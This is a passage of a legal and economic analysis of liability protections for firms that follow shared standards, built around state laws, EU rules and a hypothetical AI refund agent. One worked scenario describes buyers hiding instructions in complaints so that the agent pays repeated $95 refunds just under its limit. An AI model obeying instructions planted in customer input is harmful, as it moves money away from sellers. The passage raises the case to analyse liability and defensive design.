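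Washington accepts PCI DSS by itself, but for a much narrower purpose. If carelessness causes a breach, its law lets banks recover the cost of replacing Washington residents' cards from card processors, and from businesses that handle more than six million card transactions a year. InfoLawGroup's *FAQ on Washington State's PCI Law* (2010) describes the law as a "sword" for banks and a "shield" for compliant companies. If a breach forced banks to replace 300,000 cards at $5 each, a compliant retailer would avoid $1.5 million in liability.

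The shield depends more on the date of the retailer's last assessment than on its security on the day of the theft. If an assessor validated its compliance on 1 March 2026, the shield would cover a breach on 1 February 2027 but not one on 15 March 2027, unless a new assessment had taken place. The law also makes the assessment "nonrevocable" for this purpose, so banks cannot remove the shield by arguing, as the card industry often does after a breach, that the firm's compliance must have lapsed. This gives firms certainty, but it also protects a retailer that switched off an important control the week after its assessment.

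Texas offers only a narrow defence to firms that follow a shared standard. The Texas Business and Commerce Code prohibits certain uses of AI, such as intentionally encouraging self-harm or unlawfully discriminating. A firm that violates these prohibitions has 60 days after notice to cure the violation before the attorney general can sue, and penalties for an incurable violation run from $80,000 to $200,000. The firm escapes liability if it discovers the violation through testing, through feedback, or by following state agencies' guidelines. An internal review also counts, but only if the firm substantially complies with NIST's risk management profile for generative AI or another recognized framework. A firm that followed NIST's profile but learned of its violation from the attorney general would not qualify on that ground.

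Courts have given little guidance on how the defences in these laws work. Veridian Credit Union invoked Washington's law against the clothing retailer Eddie Bauer after a card breach in 2016, but the parties settled. Data breach suits often end in a settlement or an early dismissal, before the defendant has to prove that its programme met a standard. The Texas defence is less than a year old, and its notice period can let firms avoid court.

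### California's SB 813

In March 2025 a California bill, SB 813, proposed much broader protection. The attorney general would designate private bodies to certify AI models and applications. If a certified product injured someone or damaged property, certification would be a complete defence unless the defendant had acted intentionally. The bill's sponsor, the nonprofit Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifiers, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025).

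Supporters, including a group of academics and civil society experts, argued that AI changes too quickly for traditional agencies to keep up. They said independent experts could update safety standards faster, and legal protection would give companies a reason to follow them.

The committee's staff answered with the example of a company that notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software and puts it on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the developer. Staff also expected certifiers to compete for customers by lowering their standards. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent injured people, argued that the protection was unnecessary because a company can already tell a court that it met a meaningful standard. This argument is strong because a firm that met a good standard would already have a good case, so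 the defence would have made the most difference where the standard was inadequate.

Business groups opposed the bill too, for different reasons. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that it used vague terms such as "heightened care" and excluded industry from the certifying bodies. TechNet, a technology trade association, wanted the state to build on established standards organizations.

The protection shrank as the bill moved through the legislature.

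| Version | What certification or an audit would do for a defendant |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Defeat any injury or property claim, except for intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | Create a presumption that the developer took reasonable care, which contrary evidence could overcome |
| January 2026 | Nothing specified |
| Law signed on 9 September 2026 | Count as evidence, without settling the case |

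The legislature deleted the presumption (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026), and TechNet complained that the bill then lacked "clear incentives" (California Office of Senate Floor Analyses, *SB 813*, 2026). The final wording came from amendments (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2026). At that stage the Chamber and TechNet still objected, but the Consumer Attorneys were no longer registered opponents.

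California's enacted law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes a qualifying audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI, which is close to Hand's rule of 1932. The law also rules out liability based solely on a failure to meet one of its standards. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, explains that participation is voluntary. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the state has until January 2028 to set the criteria for designating expert auditors, so the provision on audits as evidence may have little use before then.

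Ohio's House Bill 628 would protect firms much more. According to *H.B. 628 Bill Analysis* (Maisva, 2026), a court would presume that the defendant is not liable if a licensed body had verified the AI system against the risk that caused the injury. To overcome that presumption, the injured person would have to prove that particular misconduct, such as recklessness or hiding a known risk from the verifier, caused the injury. The evidence would have to be clear and convincing, a higher standard than civil cases usually require.

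The Ohio bill does not list ordinary carelessness as misconduct. Suppose a verified AI system renews a blood pressure prescription without asking about dizziness, and the patient faints and breaks a hip. In California, the patient could argue that the auditor had missed an obvious question. Under the Ohio bill, the patient would probably lose unless the company had misled the verifier, broken one of its conditions or been reckless. The bill had hearings in March 2026, and TechNet still described it as a proposal that summer.

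Other states have been more cautious. Virginia ordered a study of independent verification in April 2026 (Fathom, 2026). In May, Connecticut's legislature approved a pilot with up to five verifying bodies. Fathom says verified companies would receive "evidentiary support" in private lawsuits, but this phrase does not specify how much weight a court must give the verification.

### Conformity and liability in the EU

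The EU treats whether a product meets regulatory requirements as a separate question from whether its maker must compensate someone it harms. The first version of SB 813 combined the two.

The AI Act deals with the first by setting requirements for high-risk systems, such as AI that assesses whether a person should get credit. European standards bodies write harmonised standards that turn those requirements into technical detail. Once the European Commission has published a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a system that conforms to the standard is presumed to meet the requirements it covers, which makes it easier for the provider to satisfy regulators. Refund agents are generally outside the high-risk categories, so following a retail permission profile would not normally create this presumption.

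The revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 deals with compensation. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless.

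If a claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the damage in question, the court presumes that the product was defective. If the product met every requirement, the court takes that into account but may still find a defect. A maker can escape liability if the defect resulted from obeying a legal requirement, but a harmonised standard is normally voluntary, so following one would not usually qualify. The maker also cannot use a contract to limit what it owes the injured person, as Doctronic tried to do in Utah with a $200 cap in its terms.

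The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, except for property and data used only for professional purposes, but not purely financial loss. A patient injured by a faulty health agent could claim under it, but a shop whose agent paid out too many refunds could not. Each country's own law still governs claims based on carelessness, since the Commission dropped a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

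### A refund agent that stayed within its profile

Suppose a US retailer lets small independent sellers use its website and deducts refunds from their balances. It buys an agent from a vendor and follows a trade association's profile exactly, with limits of $100 per refund and $2,000 a day without approval. A group of buyers receives goods in perfect condition, then sends complaints containing hidden instructions to the agent. The agent pays 20 refunds of $95 each day for ten days before a seller notices:

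20 × $95 × 10 = $19,000

Every refund was within the profile, and the sellers want their money back. The special rules would do little for either side.

| Rule | Effect on the sellers' claim |
|---|---|
| Ohio's data breach defence | None, because the buyers did not steal data |
| Washington's card law | None, because no card details leaked |
| Texas's AI act | None, because the claim is private |
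| California's SB 813 | A qualifying audit would count as evidence |
| Ohio's House Bill 628 | Probably none, because the loss is purely financial |
| EU product liability | None, even for a similar case in Europe, because the loss is purely financial |

The sellers would claim against the retailer first, because it deployed the agent. If a court reasoned as the tribunal did in Moffatt's case, the retailer could not blame the agent. The sellers' strongest claim would probably rest on their contract. If the contract allows deductions only for faulty or returned goods, the retailer broke it 200 times, and complying with the profile is no defense. If the contract requires only reasonable care in handling refunds, the profile is useful evidence that the limits were sensible.

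The sellers could reply that other marketplaces require a return scan before refunding, just as one tug company had supplied radios. They could also argue that if the retailer's own records showed a sudden rise in refunds after three days, a careful retailer would have stopped the agent then and prevented the last $13,300 of the loss. The retailer could have followed the association's limits without anyone watching the log. A separate negligence claim might still fail because US courts are often reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial loss, especially when the parties have a contract.

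The vendor's liability depends mainly on what it promised the retailer. If it promised only an agent that conformed to the association's profile, it kept that promise. If it promised an agent that resists hidden instructions, or gave the retailer misleading test results, conformity with the profile would not excuse it. The contract may also cap the vendor's liability, perhaps at a year's fees. If those fees were $6,000, the retailer would recover less than a third of the $19,000 even if the agent was plainly defective. A retailer would therefore be better protected by negotiating a promise about the agent's behaviour and a higher cap than by relying on a contract that only names the profile.

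The profile might affect each party's share of responsibility where a court can divide it. Washington's card law requires the court to assign a percentage of fault to everyone whose conduct caused the loss, and many US states divide fault similarly in negligence cases. If the vendor had ignored a known weakness and the retailer had ignored its logs, a jury might assign 40% ($7,600) to the vendor and 60% ($11,400) to the retailer. A retailer that had raised the vendor's default limit from $50 to $100 could expect a larger share, even though the profile allowed the change.

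The trade association is the hardest of the three to sue. It sold nothing to the sellers, did not operate the agent, and could not make the retailer adopt its limits. US courts have disagreed about whether organizations that write standards owe a duty to people who never dealt with them. In *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996), New Jersey's highest court held an association liable to a patient who contracted HIV from a transfusion, because it had not recommended an available screening test for donated blood. *Snyder* involved a grave physical injury and an association with great influence over blood banks, so a court could easily distinguish it from a case about refunds.

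The association's knowledge would still matter. If it chose the $100 limit after studying members' losses and published its reasons, it would have a reasonable defence. If members had reported that attackers were requesting $95 to stay under the limit, and the association neither changed the profile nor issued a warning, it would look much more like the blood bank association.

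## Why shared minimum standards can settle too low

A trade association can adopt a profile only if enough of its members accept it, and members differ in how much they let their agents do. The limit they will accept may be far looser than the one that would protect people. A weak standard for refund agents, for example, would set the dollar limit too high.

### Five firms choose a limit

Suppose five retailers want a shared limit on what a refund agent may pay without approval. Their current limits are $50, $100, $200, $500 and $1,000.

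If the standard must be one that every firm already meets, the refund limit has to be $1,000, because any lower figure would exclude at least one firm. If a majority decides, and each firm votes for the option closest to its current limit, the middle firm's limit of $200 wins, beating both $100 and $500 by three votes to two. An outside body can set the limit without regard to the five firms' current ones. For example, it might study the firms' records, find that nearly all honest refunds are under $80, and choose $100.

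| Who decides | Shared limit | Firms that must tighten | Firms that may loosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every firm must already comply | $1,000 | None | $50, $100, $200 and $500 |
| The middle firm | $200 | $500 and $1,000 | $50 and $100 |
| An outside body | $100 | $200, $500 and $1,000 | $50 |

The first rule cannot make any agent safer, and it gives four firms an excuse to raise their limits. The five limits now average $370. If every firm moved to the shared figure, the average would rise to $1,000 under the first rule but fall to $200 under the second and $100 under the third. But the firm that started at $50 would still quadruple the amount a deceived agent can pay in one refund under the second rule, and double it under the third.

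Few associations formally require unanimity, but a voluntary one can come close to needing it in practice, because a firm that dislikes a limit can leave. An outside body has the same problem unless a law or contract makes firms comply.

The US electricity industry shows how requiring a large majority can weaken a standard. Its companies help write reliability standards through NERC, and the federal energy regulator, FERC, reviews them. In 2010 FERC objected that because a draft needed two-thirds of the industry ballot, just over a third of voters could block a standard that FERC had ordered. Under the same rule, four of the five retailers would have to approve a limit. If each retailer supports only limits that it already meets, the strictest limit that can pass is $500.

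FERC can at least reject a weak standard. According to NERC's *FERC'S Criteria for Approving Reliability Standards from Order 672*, a standard need not match the industry's best practice, but it must not be a "lowest common denominator" compromise that fails to protect the grid adequately. A regulator with this power could refuse the retailers' $1,000 limit, but under the 2010 voting rules it could not have got a $100 limit through the ballot.

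### When a minimum helps, and when it shuts out rivals

Leland (1979), in *Quacks, lemons and licensing*, studied markets where sellers know the quality of what they sell and buyers do not. The blog Healthcare Economist explains the model using doctors, and the same steps apply to vendors of refund agents. Buyers cannot tell the vendors apart, so every vendor charges the same price, which reflects average quality. The best vendors could earn more elsewhere, so they leave, and average quality falls.

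Suppose vendors are spread evenly on a quality scale from 0 to 1, and the price is high enough to keep only those below 0.6. Average quality is then 0.3. A minimum of 0.2 removes the worst third of these vendors and raises the average to

(0.2 + 0.6) ÷ 2 = 0.4

Buyers will pay more when a minimum standard raises quality, which may bring some better vendors back. But the standard also leaves them with fewer vendors to choose from, and if it is too strict, that loss outweighs the gain in quality. Leland finds that some minimum is better than none where buyers can't judge quality at all. A minimum helps most when buyers care a lot about quality, when price has little effect on how much they buy, and when extra quality costs little to provide. A refund limit seems to meet the cost condition because entering a lower number costs almost nothing, although supervisors then have more refunds to review.

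Minimum standards are not always justified. Metzger, in a working paper for the FTC, agrees that hidden quality is a general problem but finds that, under a different assumption about suppliers' costs, licensing is not always desirable.

Leland also warns that an industry that writes its own standard is likely to set it too high. A demanding standard keeps competitors out, which lets the remaining firms charge more. The same standard can be too strict in some requirements and too lax in others, like the five retailers' $1,000 limit, because members resist requirements that cost them money and are happier with ones that mainly burden newcomers. Five large vendors might agree on a lax $1,000 refund limit and also require an audit that costs $50,000 a year. The audit would be a minor expense for them but could exclude a startup whose agent never pays more than $50 without approval. It therefore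 makes sense to ask which firms bear the cost of each requirement.

### Choosing a certifier

A good minimum standard can still fail if firms choose who checks them. *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) describes this choice as a trade-off. A tougher certifier is less likely to approve a product, but its approval persuades more users.

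Suppose a vendor's agent has a 50% chance of passing a strict certifier's review and a 90% chance of passing a lenient one's. If buyers can tell the certificates apart, the strict one might bring the vendor 100 customers and the lenient one 40. If they can't, either might bring 70.

| | Strict certifier | Lenient certifier |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers know the difference | 0.5 × 100 = 50 customers on average | 0.9 × 40 = 36 |
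| Buyers see no difference | 0.5 × 70 = 35 | 0.9 × 70 = 63 |

The vendor has good reason to choose the strict certifier in the first case and the lenient one in the second. The card industry's scanning companies look like the second case, since several of them passed a shop despite finding flaws.

A good product can have a lenient certifier. In Lerner and Tirole's model, owners of more attractive products choose friendlier certifiers and concede less to users, presumably because users want the product anyway. In some cases in the model, regulating the choice of certifier does no good or does harm. Chiao, Lerner and Tirole's *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations* reports a matching pattern among real standard-setting bodies. Bodies friendlier to a technology's owners asked them for fewer concessions, and better standards tended to go to friendlier bodies. These correlations come from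 organizations that set technical standards, so they are only indirect evidence about safety auditors.

### The Gujarat pollution audits

The best evidence on how to make auditors honest comes from factories in India. Since 1996, the state of Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to hire an outside auditor, who measured their pollution and reported it to the state regulator. By 2009 the regulator, the plants and the auditors all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested a replacement for this system and published the results in 2013.

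J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India* summarizes the experiment, in which researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants in two cities to a new audit system and left the other 240 in the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | Random assignment |
| Payment | The plant paid a negotiated fee, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central pool paid a fixed 45,000 rupees |
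| Re-checks | None | Staff from engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Incentive pay in the second year |

A full audit cost about 40,000 rupees, so the average fee under the old system did not cover one. Many auditors probably skipped some of the tests.

The researchers measured auditors' honesty by comparing their readings with the re-checks. Under the old system, 29% of reports falsely showed pollution below the legal limit. Reports and re-checks differed especially widely for particulate matter (soot and dust). Auditors reported that 7% of plants were over the limit, but the actual share was 59%. They also reported nearly three-quarters of plants as just below the limit, when only 19% were in that range.

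The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more accurately under the new one, so the improvement did not come from finding more honest people. A little dishonesty probably remained, because the new reports still clustered slightly below the limit.

The plants then polluted less. J-PAL reports an average reduction of 0.21 standard deviations, and its *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts it at 28%. The dirtiest plants accounted for the reduction. They had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as closure, for plants far over the limit. In the year before the study, almost 10% of plants had their water or electricity temporarily cut off as a penalty.

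Gujarat adopted the reform in 2015, using software to assign auditors at random so that neither the plant nor the regulator can choose the auditor. Other places may find this harder. The blog gulzar05 (2017) notes that the researchers raised the money for the experiment's central pool, and 3ie, an organization that studies development programmes, credits Gujarat's history of court-monitored regulation, its citizen activism, and the broad agreement that the old system had failed. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show whether random assignment would have worked without the higher fee or the re-checks.

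### Applying the Gujarat reform to software

J-PAL thinks it is reasonable to expect similar results in other audit markets. Random assignment and central payment look fairly easy to copy for AI agents. A certification body could collect a fixed fee from each vendor and pick the auditor by lottery, whereas AIUC-1 lets vendors choose among accredited auditors.

Re-checks would work well for some parts of a permission profile and badly for others. In Gujarat, both teams measured the same pollutants with the same technology and procedures. A refund limit is just as simple to re-check.

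Resistance to hidden instructions is harder to check with a second test. Two honest testers may get different results because they invent different attacks or because the vendor changed the AI model between tests, so a disagreement would not prove that the first tester lied. The certification body could reduce this problem by keeping a copy of the agent as tested and a log of every attack. The second tester could then repeat the same attacks on the same version before trying new ones.

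The effect on behaviour might also be smaller, because Gujarat's regulator could close a plant, while a private certifier can usually only withdraw a certificate. Honest audits don't fix a bad limit either, such as the five retailers' $1,000 cap.

### Firms that stop at the minimum

Once a shared limit exists, many firms may adopt it without asking whether it suits them. UK contactless cards are a recent but ambiguous example. UK Finance, a banking trade body, gives the limits as £100 per payment and £300 in total before the customer must enter a PIN. From 19 March 2026, the FCA let banks and payment providers with strong fraud controls set their own limits. O'Donnell (2026), in *Contactless card £100 payment cap axed in major rule change*, reported that Britain's leading banks would keep the £100 cap for now.

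The banks may have kept the £100 contactless limit because it works, or because nobody wanted to move first. *FCA removes contactless limit requirement* (Financial Institutions News, 2025) reports that several of the 19 industry respondents wanted to keep a common limit, and that 84% of public respondents opposed the change. Whatever the reason, the banks kept the shared limit, at least at first, when they were allowed to loosen it, and that probably protected customers. If the sector had started with a limit that was too generous, the same inertia would have left customers exposed.

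Tiers give firms a reason to do better than the minimum. EU payment rules let a provider skip strong customer authentication for low-risk online payments, up to an amount that depends on its record of fraud. The European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU)* (2017) sets three tiers for that amount.

| Largest payment without the check | Highest fraud rate for cards | Highest fraud rate for credit transfers |
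|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

The fraud rate is the value of fraudulent payments divided by the value of all payments of that type over 90 days. A provider with €10 million of online card payments and €5,000 of fraud has a rate of 0.05%, so it qualifies for the €250 tier. If fraud rises to €8,000, the rate becomes 0.08%. Under *Exemptions from Strong Customer Authentication*, a chapter of the same rules, the provider must report this to the authorities immediately. After two consecutive quarters above 0.06%, it drops to the €100 tier. It can return to the €250 tier after one quarter within the limit.

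A retail association could copy this design. Every refund agent might start with a $50 limit, and firms that kept bad refunds below set rates could move up to $100 or $200. This would reward careful firms, and a firm whose losses rose would have its limit lowered without waiting for a committee to meet. The scheme would depend on honest loss figures, so it would need auditors the firms did not choose. It would also suit small shops poorly, because luck could decide their tier. If a shop pays 200 refunds of similar size in a quarter, one bad refund is a rate of 0.5%.

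There is better evidence for the customer check than for the tiers. EBA (2025), a joint report by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, finds that strong authentication has helped reduce fraud. Card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the European Economic Area, where the law does not require the check. Those recipients may differ in other ways, so the check may not explain the whole gap. The report also finds that new types of fraud often target exempted payments, which makes it risky to set a tier too generously. Other new types trick customers into approving the payment themselves, so more approval points would not stop all fraud.

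A lighter remedy is for each firm to publish its own limit next to the shared one and explain the difference. The $50 firm could advertise its caution, an airline could explain why it needs $1,000, and a buyer could see which firms had copied the standard. The Indian state of Maharashtra tried something related by publishing star ratings of factories' pollution. J-PAL reports that in the pilot, a public rating seemed to make the regulator more likely to send a plant a legally actionable notice. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether the plants polluted less.

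People who bear the losses could also set stricter limits for themselves. The FCA's *Greater flexibility to be given for setting future contactless limits* encourages banks to let customers choose their own contactless limit or turn the feature off, as many high street banks already do. On a marketplace that deducts refunds from sellers' balances, each seller could lower the agent's limit to $25 for that seller's goods.

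### One flaw in every firm's profile

A shared profile can also fail for every company that uses it at the same time. Suppose the five retailers either write their own profiles or share one, and each profile has an independent 10% chance per year of containing a flaw that thieves find and use.

| | Five separate profiles | One shared profile |
|---|---|---|
| At least one firm robbed | 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41% | 10% |
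| All five robbed | 0.1⁵ = 0.001% | 10% |
| Average number of firms robbed | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The average is the same, but the shared profile replaces frequent small failures with rare large ones. When one retailer fails alone, the other four can learn from it and fix their own agents in time, but they have no such warning if all five fail together.

Sharing a profile also changes the 10% chance of a damaging flaw. More experts will examine a profile that the whole sector uses, and if their work cut that chance to 4%, the average number of firms robbed would fall to 0.2. But thieves would also search harder, because one discovery would work against every retailer.

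Publishing a $100 limit also tells thieves to request $95. Retailers can respond by sending a random share of small refunds to a supervisor, at a rate they keep secret. If the share is 5% and thieves request 20 refunds of $95 in a day, the chance that a supervisor sees at least one of them is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

The supervisor still has to recognize the fraud, but honest customers would rarely notice the check. Different retailers could use different rates, which would restore some of the variety that a shared profile removes.

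Revising the standard in response to incidents would deal with flaws that become visible only after an attack. The association could agree in advance that if three members report the same trick within a week, the shared limit drops to $25 until the association publishes a fix. The EU's payment tiers work on a similar principle, but they respond only after two bad quarters. That is far too slow here, since the thieves who stole Drift's tokens copied data from many companies within 11 days. The association would have to check the reports, because a competitor could invent three incidents to slow everyone's refunds.

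Expiry dates would force a review even if nobody reported an incident. If the shared limit disappeared on its expiry date, agents could end up with no limit at all, so the profile should instead require approval for every refund until members agree on a new figure. This would also change the vote. Under the two-thirds rule, the retailers with high limits could block a $100 limit and carry on as before. If blocking it meant that a supervisor had to approve every refund, the four firms whose agents now pay $100 or more would probably all prefer the $100 limit, and four votes would be enough to pass it.
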